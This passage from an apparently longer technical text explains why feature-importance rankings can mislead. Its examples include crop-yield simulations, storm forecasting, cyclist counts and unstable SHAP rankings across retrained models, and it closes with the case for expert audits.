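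One column can have several roles at once. High temperatures can damage a crop directly, dry out the soil and indicate the time of year, and a single importance score combines all three.

### A test on simulated harvests

Researchers can check whether a ranking has picked up stand-ins only if they know what causes the outcome. Sweet and colleagues therefore used yields from LPJmL, which simulates maize growth from daily weather using processes such as photosynthesis, respiration and water supply. They trained random forests to predict yield anomalies, which are departures from the long-term trend at each location. The data had about 1.5 million rows, each covering one growing season at one location.

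Thirty of the 37 features were monthly averages of rainfall, temperature and solar radiation, starting three months before sowing. The other seven described extremes, such as the numbers of frost days and unusually warm days.

Sweet and colleagues kept the features and the settings of the forests the same and changed only how they chose the test rows. They used cross-validation, which divides the rows into parts called folds, trains a model on all but one fold, tests it on that fold, and repeats this until every fold has had its turn. They used 20 folds each time and compared six ways of forming them:

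- at random
- by year, in consecutive blocks
- by latitude
- by location, in clusters of nearby points
- by location and year together
- by climate, in clusters of rows with similar values across the 37 features, wherever and whenever they occurred

With random folds, the forests had an R² of 0.82. Sweet and colleagues had also set aside the last six years and two whole regions. A forest trained on all the remaining data had an R² of only 0.40 on new years in new regions. The random folds made the test too easy because neighbouring points have similar weather in the same year, so almost every test row had near-copies in the training data. A second crop simulator, pDSSAT, showed the same pattern, with an R² of 0.62 on random folds and 0.25 on new years and regions.

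The permutation rankings changed as well. The rank correlation between random folds and climate clusters was 0.71, and one feature moved further than any other:

| Feature | Random folds | Climate clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Solar radiation three months before sowing | 5th of 37 | Bottom third |
| Solar radiation three months after sowing | Important, but below 5th | 5th of 37 |

Sunlight three months before sowing could affect the crop only indirectly, by warming or drying the soil, so any effect should be far smaller than that of sunlight on the growing leaves. Sweet and colleagues therefore consider the ranking from climate clusters the most plausible. When they deleted all three features for that early month, accuracy fell slightly in cross-validation but rose slightly on new years and regions.

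Some results didn't depend on the folds. Rainfall in the second and third months after sowing and the number of unusually warm days ranked high under all six methods. Agreement across different splits is a reason to take a feature more seriously.

The evidence against early sunlight is still indirect, because Sweet and colleagues judged plausibility from what they knew of the simulator. They could have tested it by rerunning LPJmL with different sunlight before sowing and measuring how much the yields changed.

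### Why the split changes the ranking

The forests hardly changed from one method to another. Their training data differed by only about 5% of the rows, and their built-in importance scores, which don't use test rows, were nearly identical. The forests must therefore have relied on early sunlight to about the same extent each time, but this helped them predict the test rows under some methods and not others.

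One possible reason is that permutation importance shuffles values only within the test fold. The shuffled rows stay fairly realistic when the fold is a cluster of similar climates, but with random folds a row can end up with several frost days and a minimum temperature well above freezing. Sweet and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the random folds and replacing each feature with realistic artificial values. The ranking stayed close to the original, so unrealistic rows were probably not the main cause.

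They think extrapolation is a better explanation. When a whole climate is missing from the training data, patterns that hold only in the other climates don't help the forest make predictions for the missing one. Shuffling a feature that contributes only to such patterns reduces accuracy only slightly, so its importance drops. Features that keep their importance still help in unfamiliar conditions, and these are more likely to be causes.

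This fits the idea that early sunlight stood in for location. It correlated little with yield anomalies by itself, so the forest must have used it in combination with other features. It may have roughly indicated the region, and so how much rain or heat matters there. Early sunlight also ranked lower with folds based on latitude or location. Folds based on year did not have this effect, because every test year contains the same places as the training years. The ranking from yearly folds had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the one from random folds.

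Forecasters are commonly advised to test on later years. Yearly folds gave a more realistic estimate of accuracy than random folds, but left this ranking almost unchanged. An analyst who suspects that a feature stands in for location has to test the model on new locations or climates.

Random folds also gave the most consistent scores from one fold to the next, so an analyst who takes consistency as a sign of certainty would have trusted the least plausible ranking most.

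The choice of folds also affects the model if the analyst uses them to select features. When Sweet and colleagues used each method of making folds to tune the forests and choose up to 20 features, climate clusters and yearly folds both led to a median R² of 0.42 on new years and regions, compared with 0.37 for random folds. A harder test isn't always better, though, since clusters of nearby points did much worse than any other method.

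Results from climate clusters depend on how the analyst forms them. Sweet and colleagues didn't put the features on a common scale first, so columns with large numbers probably influenced the clusters most. They also tested only random forests and permutation importance, so the effect on SHAP rankings could differ. They suggest that random folds may be better for learning what the model relies on under familiar conditions.

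### Stand-ins that pass every test

The group later turned the same idea, that causes should keep predicting in new conditions, into a method for choosing features. Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven method for identifying climate drivers of agricultural yield failure*, start from daily weather and look for the few summaries that best predict a failed maize harvest in the United States, meaning a yield in the lowest 10% for that place. The method has four steps:

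1. Draw 30 random time windows around the growing season and summarise each weather variable in each window, for example by its average, its maximum or the number of days below freezing. Do this 100 times to get 100 pools of candidate features.
2. From each pool, select ten features one at a time, according to how well they help a model predict failures in held-out years.
3. Group the selected features that describe the same variable, in the same way, at about the same time. Merge each of the ten largest groups into one feature.
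4. Fit a logistic regression to these ten features.

This study is an unusually clear test because the table contained columns known to have no effect on the simulated yields. Sweet and colleagues again used yields from LPJmL and pDSSAT, along with ten weather variables. Neither simulator uses relative humidity, specific humidity (the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air) or air pressure, and pDSSAT doesn't use wind speed either. Yet in both simulators, years when the harvest failed had drier air and lighter winds.

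Sweet and colleagues selected the features using only the first 30% of growing seasons, at latitudes above 35° north. The ten-feature models still predicted well in later decades and farther south. The correlation between the predicted and actual shares of places with failed harvests each year ranged from 0.75 to 0.91.

They then repeated the last stages of the selection 100 times with different samples of the pools, and counted how often an unused variable was among the final ten features. They did this both for the raw yields and for detrended yields, from which they had subtracted a seven-year moving average:

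| Simulator | Raw yields | Detrended yields |
|---|---|---|
| pDSSAT | None | Specific humidity in 97 repeats, relative humidity in 3 |
| LPJmL | Specific humidity in 3 repeats, air pressure in 3 | None |

In three of the four cases, the method removed nearly all the stand-ins. In the fourth, it selected specific humidity 97 times out of 100, although humidity has no effect on yields in pDSSAT. An analyst with real data would probably have taken this as strong evidence that humidity affects yields.

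A likely reason is that humidity is physically linked to rain and heat. Dry air goes with a lack of rain in most places and decades, so testing on new years or regions can't expose the mistake, whereas the link between early sunlight and location breaks down when the test rows come from a different climate. Sweet and colleagues could identify the mistake only because they knew which variables the simulator reads. An agronomist studying real maize would find this harder, because dry air can also harm plants directly.

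### German wheat

SHAP has the same problem with real harvest data. Baatz (2025), in *Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield*, predicted winter wheat yields in German regions from features such as monthly temperature, frost days and indices of unusually wet or dry months. He tested random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network with many sets of features.

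Baatz set aside all the data from 2004, when yields were high, and 2018, when they were low, for validation, and used a random 10% of the remaining data as a separate test set. Every model had a positive R² on the random test set. But some versions of each of the four kinds of model had an R² below zero on the two held-out years, meaning they did worse than a constant average.

The forests and XGBoost models that failed on the held-out years still produced credible SHAP rankings. The two kinds of model also produced strongly correlated SHAP values. Two models trained on the same table can easily learn the same stand-in, so their agreement is less reassuring than analysts often assume.

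The paper makes it hard to judge how misleading the rankings were. Baatz describes the failing models' accuracy only as positive or negative, without giving R² values, and doesn't name the highest-ranked features. An agronomist therefore can't check whether those features were wrong or merely came from a poor model.

Baatz also made a simpler and perhaps more informative comparison, using reference models whose only feature was the region's average yield. These did relatively well on both tests, and only a few of the models with weather features beat them. If knowing the region improves predictions that much, a weather column can gain importance just by helping the model identify the region.

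Failing models tended to have high SHAP values for a few features, while successful ones had smaller values across many. Baatz suggests that unstable models may rely too much on spurious correlations. But the failing models also tended to have fewer features, which makes each feature's share of a prediction larger. A concentrated ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed, and testing the model on unusual years is a much more direct check.

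### Severe storms

Weather forecasters have the opposite problem to crop scientists, because nearly all their columns describe weather. *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2022) examines three logistic regressions that use features from an experimental forecasting system to predict whether a storm will produce a tornado, severe hail or severe wind. It also examines the random forest that predicts freezing roads.

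Flora and colleagues ranked the features of each model with nine or ten methods, including SHAP and several versions of permutation importance. On average, two methods shared six of their top ten features. The methods agreed on the position of only two or three, even though the researchers counted a difference of one place as agreement.

For the tornado model, two versions of permutation importance ranked the north–south wind near the ground first. A method based on small changes to each feature ranked the length of the storm's track first, and all the other methods ranked rotation in the lowest two kilometres first. Flora and colleagues found all of these rankings physically plausible. They warn that relying on a single ranking could lead to confirmation bias, since a meteorologist could find a good reason for whichever feature came first.

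Overlapping weather columns can even make an effect appear reversed. Storms that reflect radar signals more strongly are more likely to produce large hail, and the hail model's table had several columns for this reflectivity. But higher values in one of them, the maximum reflectivity between three and five kilometres up, lowered the predicted chance of hail. Other columns, such as updraft speed and overall reflectivity, already predicted hail well, and the model used this one to correct the predictions based on them.

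This column tied for the most important feature in the hail model by the median of all the methods. But methods that first shuffle every column and then restore them one at a time ranked it among the least important, because it has nothing to correct when the other columns are shuffled.

In the second part of the study, Flora and colleagues removed correlated features. They deleted some by hand, such as averages over the whole storm that closely tracked its peak values, and used a lasso-style logistic regression to drop other redundant ones. This left the three storm models with about 30 or fewer of their original 113 features, and the road model with 11 of 30. The models predicted about as well as before, even though the hail model no longer had its top-ranked feature.

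The methods then agreed much more closely. Flora and colleagues measured disagreement by the spread of each feature's ranks, giving more weight to the top features. Disagreement fell from 30.14 to 2.82 for the hail model and by a factor of two to three for the other three models. Part of this drop is automatic, because a feature can't be as far out of place in a list of 30 as in a list of 113.

The methods agreed better after the reduction, but the top features for tornadoes and severe wind changed. The original ones mostly described conditions near the ground, averaged over the storm, while the new ones mostly described the storm's peak intensity at middle levels. Two models of about equal accuracy therefore led to different conclusions about what matters in a storm.

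To check which scores best reflected a feature's contribution to accuracy, they also trained new models on 5,000 random subsets of the features and compared each model's accuracy with the sum of its features' importance scores. With the reduced tables, ordinary permutation importance, SHAP and the regression coefficients were consistently among the best. Like the test of Causal SHAP on the bowel data, this test doesn't show whether a feature is a cause or only a good stand-in for one.

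Removing correlated columns makes a ranking easier to read, but each remaining column also stands in for the deleted columns it was correlated with. If an analyst drops rainfall and keeps humidity, humidity will rank higher, and nothing in the table will show that rainfall may be the reason. Analysts should list the deleted columns next to the ones that replaced them, so readers can see what a high score might stand for.

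### Weather rankings and public decisions

Vu and colleagues offer their wildfire explanations to emergency planners and policymakers. They calculated SHAP values only for fires the model predicted correctly, so the results don't explain its wrong predictions. Still, there seems to be no clear documented case in which a ranking of weather features alone changed a public decision.

Power companies use weather-based models to assess where their equipment might start a fire. PG&E, a large Californian utility, has one for its overhead lines. E3, a consultancy, reviewed the 2021 version and concentrated on the parts that estimate the chance of ignition directly from weather, vegetation and equipment data, because that approach was new (E3, 2022). This expert check of the model's design is fairly close to, but different from, correcting a ranking that someone was about to act on.

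At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, Araújo and Naimi combined many species distribution models to forecast where the climate would suit the virus. Ecologists normally use these models to predict where an animal or plant can live, based on the climate of the places where people have found it. Araújo and Naimi argued that climate was likely to be a primary regulator of the virus's spread. A government that accepted this might have expected some regions to be safer than others, or relaxed its measures as the weather changed.

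Chipperfield, Benito and colleagues replied within months. The same five ecologists also warned in *Species distribution models are inappropriate for COVID-19* (Carlson, Chipperfield and colleagues, 2020) that such models were unlikely to give new insights and "could mislead policymakers at a critical moment". Early in a pandemic, cases are reported mostly in places that travellers have reached and where doctors are testing. If many of these places happen to have similar weather, climate can predict the cases well by standing in for location.

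In August 2020, Carlson and other researchers at Georgetown University published a broader correction. They believed that misconceptions about the weather had created false confidence and distorted people's sense of the risk, according to the Georgetown University Medical Center press release *Misconceptions About Weather and Seasonality Impact COVID-19 Response* (2020). They didn't deny that weather could matter. Many scientists expected COVID-19 to become seasonal once enough people were immune, according to the version on Medical Xpress, a science news site. But researchers believed at the time that every kind of intervention, medical or not, affected transmission more than any environmental factor, so governments could not yet plan their measures around the seasons.

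## What averaged importances hide

Governments planning for a pandemic want to know how much the weather matters as a whole. Analysts often answer such questions by adding or averaging the scores of related columns, such as humidity and wind. Those scores are already averages over the rows of the table, and sometimes over several retrained models. Any of these averages can hide something that would change a decision.

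### Adding up the scores of a group

Suppose a model of a shop's daily sales has five weather columns and two staffing columns, with these importance scores:

| Group | Scores | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.20, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Staffing | 0.08, 0.07 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

Staffing ranks first when the scores in each group are averaged, but weather ranks first when they are summed. Averaging also hides that one weather column has the highest score in the table, because the other four weather columns pull the group's mean down to a quarter of that score. Adding five columns of random numbers to the weather group would halve its mean to 0.025, even though the weather would matter as much as before.

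A sum avoids this problem but gives the wrong total when columns overlap. Suppose a model has two identical columns with variance 1 and predicts their common value by averaging them. Shuffling one column moves each prediction by half the difference between two independent values. The squared difference averages 2, so the mean squared error rises by a quarter of that, or 0.5. The other column also scores 0.5, so the sum is 1. But shuffling both columns together, so that each row gets both values from the same other row, raises the mean squared error by 2.

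The sum is too low because, when the analyst shuffles one column, the other still holds the correct value. More copies lower the sum further. With ten identical columns, each would score 0.02, for a sum of 0.2, but shuffling all ten together would still raise the error by 2. With refitting importance, the sum would be zero, although deleting all the copies would raise the error by 1.

Sums can also be too high. For a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling a group $G$ of columns together costs

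$$2\,\text{Var}\Big(\sum_{j \in G} \beta_j x_j\Big)$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$. Suppose a wildfire model uses the gap between the day's highest and lowest temperatures, so their coefficients are 1 and −1. Let both columns have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Each scores 2 alone, which adds up to 4. But the gap has a variance of only 0.2, so shuffling the two together costs 0.4. Most of the 4 comes from days with absurd gaps, which appear only because the analyst shuffled one temperature without the other.

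### Scoring a group directly

Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, define a permutation score for a whole group as

$$\text{PI}_G = E\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_G, X_{-G}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

where $\tilde X_G$ holds the group's values from another row and $X_{-G}$ holds the row's own values for all other features. This is group importance by joint shuffling. The shuffled values fit together because they come from one real row, but they may not fit the columns outside the group. Shuffling all the weather columns of the sales model could still put a snowstorm in July.

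Au and colleagues recommend sorting features into roughly independent groups. For the shop, that might mean putting the month in the same group as the weather. The shuffled rows would then be realistic, but the score would no longer separate the weather from the season.

An analyst can score a group in several other ways, depending on the question:

- **How well does the model predict from this group alone?** Shuffle every column, then put the group's values back and see how much the error falls.
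- **What would a new model lose without the group?** Delete all its columns and train again.
- **How much of the model's accuracy should each group get credit for?** Calculate Shapley values with whole groups as the players. With eight groups, this takes only 256 combinations, however many columns they contain.

Different ways of measuring importance can give very different results when two groups of features carry the same information. If the weather and the calendar both indicate the season, either group may predict sales well alone, yet deleting one and retraining the model may reduce accuracy very little.

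For additive models, a group score requires neither shuffling nor retraining. These models add up one curve per feature, and sometimes a few terms for pairs of features. If $f_j(x_{ij})$ is the contribution of feature $j$ in row $i$, the score that Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* is

$$I_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\sum_{j \in G} f_j(x_{ij})\Big|$$

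A group importance score works like global SHAP importance, except that the analyst adds up the group's contributions in each row before taking the absolute value. The group's score can never exceed the sum of its features' individual scores, and adding a column of noise to the group hardly changes it. Analysts can choose the groups after training, and the groups may overlap.

Bosschieter and colleagues tested the score on simulated tables of a million rows with two features:

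| Relation between the two features | Group score |
|---|---|
| One is a copy of the other | About the sum of the single scores |
| Independent, with opposite effects | Slightly above either single score |
| Closely correlated, with opposite effects | Below either single score |

The last row calls for caution because a group of features can get a low score even when each feature matters. Bosschieter and colleagues use the example of age, which raises the risk of some diseases, and medication, which lowers it. Older patients tend to take more medication, so the two contributions largely cancel and the group gets a low score. A hospital that ignored the group because of its low score could overlook a drug that keeps its patients well. Analysts should therefore show each feature's score next to the group score.

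A group score is most useful when no single column measures what matters. In one case study, Bosschieter and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 hip replacements to examine how living conditions in a patient's community relate to the risk of death. Many columns each measure a small part of those conditions, so their importance could easily be overlooked in a ranking of single columns.

### Which data should a city collect?

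Kaiser, Klein and Kaack (2024), in *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates*, used joint shuffling to help cities choose data sources. They wanted to estimate the number of cyclists on every street in Berlin, but the city had permanent counters at only 20 locations. Their table had 184 features from eight sources:

| Source | Features |
|---|---|
| Strava, an app that records rides | 91 |
| Infrastructure and land use | 31 |
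| Bike-sharing | 18 |
| Socioeconomic data | 15 |
| Motor traffic | 12 |
| Weather | 10 |
| Time | 5 |
| Holidays | 2 |

Kaiser and colleagues explain why they couldn't add up the scores of individual columns to compare data sources. Tree models' built-in scores are often too high for features that contribute little, so a sum would favour sources with many columns. Permutation scores are affected by overlap between columns. If an analyst shuffled one Strava column, the other 90 would still contain much of the same information.

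Each data source's importance to a trained XGBoost model was measured by shuffling its columns together 100 times. Strava ranked first, followed by time, infrastructure and socioeconomic data. Time had only five columns, so the ranking didn't simply follow the number of columns.

Strava counts are a proxy for bike traffic. If more cyclists recorded their rides, the counts would rise but the streets would be no busier. No weather feature ranked in the top four, although temperature ranked high in the bike-rental forest. This may be because more people record rides on fine days, so the Strava columns already contain much of the weather's effect.

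The ranking is only a rough guide to which data a city should buy, because joint shuffling doesn't measure how well a model retrained without a source would perform. Refitting the model without each source would measure this more directly.

The choice of test rows may also have affected the ranking. Kaiser and colleagues measured accuracy by leaving out one whole station at a time, but they calculated importance with ordinary cross-validation folds, which probably put days from the same station in both the training and the test data. The infrastructure group includes latitude and longitude, so it may have ranked high partly because the coordinates identify the station, which wouldn't help on a street where nobody has counted cyclists.

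The model's accuracy also varied between stations, with a percentage error of about 20% at more than half of them and above 80% at some others. A single ranking for the city doesn't show whether the same features matter at the low-error and high-error stations.

### Effects in a few rows

An average over rows can make a strong but rare effect look minor. In the earlier small case, the outcome was $3a + b$ plus noise, and $a$ scored 18 to $b$'s 2. Now suppose that $a$ has this effect in only a tenth of the rows, which another column marks, and no effect in the rest:

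| Rows | Permutation importance of $a$ | Permutation importance of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| The tenth where $a$ has an effect | 18 | 2 |
| All other rows | 0 | 2 |
| Whole table | 1.8 | 2 |

Feature $b$ now ranks first, although $a$ is nine times as important in the rows where it matters. The score for the whole table is the average of the subgroup scores, weighted by each subgroup's share of the rows. Global SHAP importance hides $a$'s effect in those rows even more, because it doesn't square the large changes. If both features are normally distributed, the SHAP importance of $a$ is 0.24 and that of $b$ is 0.80.

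In *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects*, Tiger, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) describe an industrial project that encountered this problem with weather data. The project's model predicts how long an event, such as maintenance or a person on the tracks, will disrupt train traffic. People on the project believed weather was important, so the team put significant effort into checking weather records and matching them to the events. After cleaning, the table had about 36,000 events.

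The team was surprised that the weather columns made little difference to the results. But the SHAP values showed that these columns did affect the predictions when it was very cold or very windy. The team judged the model by its average error, and such conditions were too rare to change that. If the railway had looked only at average importance, it might have dropped the weather columns and made its forecasts worse on the most difficult days.

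Tiger and colleagues don't say how large the effect was in extreme weather, and rarity may not be the whole explanation. Staff assign each event to a category, such as frozen switchgear, and these categories were by far the most important features. A category like that implies that the weather caused the problem, so some of the weather's importance could shift to the category, as it did from smoking to blood pressure.

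The error measure also determines which rows count most. When the team transformed the durations to suit the model better, the mean absolute error fell by 10%, but the mean squared error, which gives more weight to long disruptions, rose by a few percent. The team accepted this because the organisation cared most about short delays. A railway more concerned about long delays should rank features by squared error or score long disruptions separately.

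### Differences between subgroups

A feature can matter equally in two subgroups but have opposite effects. Suppose extra rain raises yields on dry farms and lowers them by the same amount on waterlogged farms, and there are equally many of each. Shuffling the rainfall values makes predictions worse for both kinds of farm, so rain gets a high permutation importance. But a chart of the average prediction at each level of rainfall would be flat, because the two effects cancel. Neither the ranking nor the chart would show that the dry farms need irrigation and the waterlogged ones need drainage.

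Combining subgroups can also reverse an effect that has the same direction in all of them, as happened with discounts in the subscription example.

*InterpreTabNet* (2024) uses a neural network that selects features in several steps, and applies it separately to men and women in census data on income. The first step relied mainly on type of employer, occupation, race and capital gains for men, and on age, education and marital status for women. The paper treats the lack of overlap as a sign that the model is robust, but a network retrained on the same men might also select different features. An analyst would have to retrain the network several times for each sex to tell whether the difference reflects sex or variation between training runs.

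An analyst can look for subgroups in the data instead of choosing them in advance. *Local MDI+* (2025) calculates importance scores for each row and groups rows with similar scores. For house prices in Miami, the groups were geographically compact and had different important features. Using a separate linear regression for each group reduced the error by 40% compared with one regression for all houses. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because several regressions can fit more patterns than one.

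Searching the data can reveal differences that a fixed list of subgroups misses. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) reanalyses a clinical trial to find which patients benefited most from treatment. The subgroups an algorithm found differed much more in their response than those the trial had specified in advance. The original analysis treated each racial group separately, and many of these groups were small. The algorithm combined them and found that most of the variation associated with race depended only on whether a patient was white.

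But an algorithm that compares many possible subgroups will tend to choose some that differ only by chance. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, warn about this selection bias, although they agree that averages can conceal important variation. A few precautions make scores for subgroups easier to trust:

- Choose the subgroups before looking at the scores, or find them in one half of the rows and score them in the other half.
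- Give the number of rows in each subgroup and the spread of the scores. One percent of 36,000 events is only 360.
- Show the direction of each effect as well as its size.
- State whether the shuffling stayed within the subgroup. Shuffling temperature only among winter days keeps the rows realistic, but temperature may then score low simply because it varies less in winter.
- Say whether the scores come from one model or from a separate model for each subgroup, which has fewer rows to learn from.

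### Why retraining changes the ranking

A ranking can also change when an analyst retrains the same kind of model on the same data. Boosted trees, for example, often use a random sample of rows and columns for each tree, so the result depends on the random seed. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measures of the size of cell nuclei are correlated at 0.98. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) compared 50 XGBoost models in *The Attribution Impossibility* and found that retraining reversed the order of these two features 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

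Caraker and colleagues prove that this problem has no perfect solution. When features are collinear, meaning closely correlated with one another, no ranking can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it places one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- **Stable:** it stays the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

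To see why, take two features and two models that predict equally well. The first model gives feature $j$ the higher score, and the second gives it to feature $k$. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for the second model, but that model scores $k$ higher, so the ranking isn't faithful to it. Placing $k$ above $j$ makes the ranking unfaithful to the first model for the same reason. Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem with Lean, a proof-checking program.

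The proof is short because it assumes that good models disagree about the two features. This assumption is called the Rashomon property, after Breiman's term for many different models describing the same data equally well. It holds when the two features are interchangeable, so training is equally likely to favour either.

When boosted trees split early on one of two similar features, that feature tends to get more of the later splits too, because the other can contribute only the information that the two don't share. In theory, at a correlation of $\rho$, the first feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as the other, or about five times as many when $\rho = 0.9$. In experiments at that correlation, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) finds that this process concentrates SHAP importance on an arbitrary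 feature. Random forests train their trees independently, so similar features tend to get similar scores.

Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs among the correlated features in 32,581 loans from LendingClub. An applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, so it ranked higher in every model.

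It is less clear how large the difference must be. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.5, features stopped changing places once their coefficients differed by 0.2. With a correlation of 0.9, the same difference gave a flip rate of 48%. But in a second simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the flip rate at that difference was zero.

### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each with different seeds. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate of more than 10%:

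| Datasets | Unstable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52 of 77 | 68% |
| Fewer than 20 features | 12 of 34 | 35% |
| 20 features or more | 40 of 43 | 93% |

Of the 77 datasets, 71 (92%) had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. When Caraker and colleagues repeated the test on eight datasets with different training settings, 50% to 75% of the datasets were unstable.

A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair, which may be near the bottom of the ranking, and wide tables have many more pairs. The figure therefore isn't the share of datasets in which the top feature changes, although the paper's introduction suggests it is. Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But chance can also push a fairly stable pair over the 10% limit. A pair whose order reverses in 5% of models would exceed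 that limit in about 8% of 20-model tests, and some tables contain hundreds of pairs.

Unstable rankings can still have serious consequences. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five related income features, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason depending on the model. The main reason most often switched between salary and bonus, so scoring the income features as a group would probably have prevented many of these differences.

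This kind of instability is easy to miss. If XGBoost uses all the rows and columns for every tree, it produces the same ranking whatever the seed. When Caraker and colleagues instead trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, the ranking changed again. Analysts should therefore vary the rows as well as the seed.

### Averaging over 25 models or more

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness and allowing ties. Their method, DASH, works as follows:

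1. Train at least 25 models with different seeds.
2. Calculate the global SHAP importance of every feature in each model.
3. Average each feature's scores over the models.
4. Report two features as tied if the difference between them is small compared with how much it varies between models.

For the last step, let $\bar d$ be the average difference between two features' scores, $s$ its standard deviation over the models, and $M$ the number of models. The test statistic is

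$$Z = \frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

and a value below 1.96 means a tie. The method changes only the explanation, so the company can go on using its original model for predictions.

In simulations with groups of correlated features, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. The paper's summary promises less than 1%, which is too optimistic for closely matched features. The two size measures in the breast cancer data still had a flip rate of 29.8% with 25 models. If $\Delta$ is the true average difference and $\sigma$ its standard deviation between models, keeping the flip rate to 5% takes about

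$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. For that pair, the formula gives 120. Reporting a tie seems more sensible than training that many models to separate two measures of the same thing.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature-importance ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from 10,000 nearly optimal trees. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the agreement was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset but −0.22 for a bank dataset. When the best 100 trees replaced the single tree, the agreement rose to 0.89 and 0.64. A moderate number of models can therefore reproduce much of the ranking from a far larger set.

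Averaging also makes it harder to choose a convenient explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) warns of "explanation hackability", in which someone trains many equally accurate models and reports the one whose ranking suits them. A lender, for example, could do this to keep a sensitive feature out of its top five. To do the same with an average, the lender would have to influence the whole set of models.

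However, the average may not describe any of the models. Suppose two features are near-duplicates and each model uses only one of them, while a third feature contributes the same amount every time:

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_3$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The average ranks $x_3$ first, although it ranks second in both models. Scoring $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a group before averaging would solve this, because the group scores 1 in each model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) raises a similar concern about genetics, where researchers often publish a list of genes combined from several models. It proposes checking whether any single fitted model uses every gene on the list. If none does, the genes may never have worked together as a predictor.

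### When every model uses the same proxy

Averaging over models makes a ranking more stable, but it doesn't correct an error that the models share. As the number of models grows, a feature's average score approaches its average across all the models that this table and training method could produce. In the kidney example, an analyst could train a thousand models without the diabetes column and get a very precise score for insulin, even though insulin has no effect on the kidneys. In the crop-yield studies, repeating the selection 100 times also didn't reveal that humidity was a stand-in.

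Averaging can even add a proxy to the list. If half the models use a driver and the other half use its proxy, each gets half the credit. Reporting them as tied accurately summarizes the models, but a manager could easily conclude that both are worth changing.

Measures of reliability have the same limit. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index equal to $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the scores after a small disturbance. One version measures the change after retraining, and another measures it after adding a redundant column. A program that gave the same scores for every model would get a perfect 1 on the retraining version. Sengupta and colleagues state that the index complements checks of correctness and causal analysis but doesn't replace them.

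*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) also treats missing confounders as a separate problem from the existence of many good models. Retraining can show how much those models disagree, but it can't add a variable that nobody recorded.

To find out which of two correlated features has the larger effect, someone usually has to change one and observe the outcome. Caraker and colleagues calculate that the number of cases needed is proportional to $1/(1-r)^2$, where $r$ is the correlation that remains between the features during the experiment. If changing one feature usually also changes the other, so that $r$ is 0.9, the experiment needs 100 times as many cases as one that changes the first feature alone.

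## How domain experts audit a ranking

An organisation can't run an experiment on every feature near the top of a ranking. It can start with a domain audit, in which people who understand what causes the outcome, such as doctors, farmers or maintenance engineers, review the ranking. The audit helps the organisation decide which features are worth testing and which nobody should act on.

### The argument for an audit

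The case for an audit has four premises:

1. Importance scores describe what a model relies on, or which features are associated with the outcome.
2. People deciding what to change need to know the effect of changing it.
3. Observational data, meaning records of what happened without anyone assigning values at random, rarely settle such effects alone.
4. People who know the subject have some of the missing information.

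Importance scores and causal effects sometimes agree. They did for the economy in the subscription example, but only because the economy had no confounders, which an analyst can't learn from the scores. Causal Shapley values also depend on outside knowledge, in the form of a causal diagram. Hospital records are particularly risky to interpret causally because much of what they contain reflects staff decisions. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, warn that a model may just learn what a clinician is likely to do next.

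Another objection is that many decisions only need a forecast. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes a model of pneumonia deaths that suits a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment. A forecast is enough for the insurer, which wants to know what happens to patients under the care they normally get. It is not enough when acting on it changes that care. A hospital deciding which pneumonia patients to send home needs more than a forecast of who will survive, because its records show who survived with hospital care, and sending patients home takes that care away.

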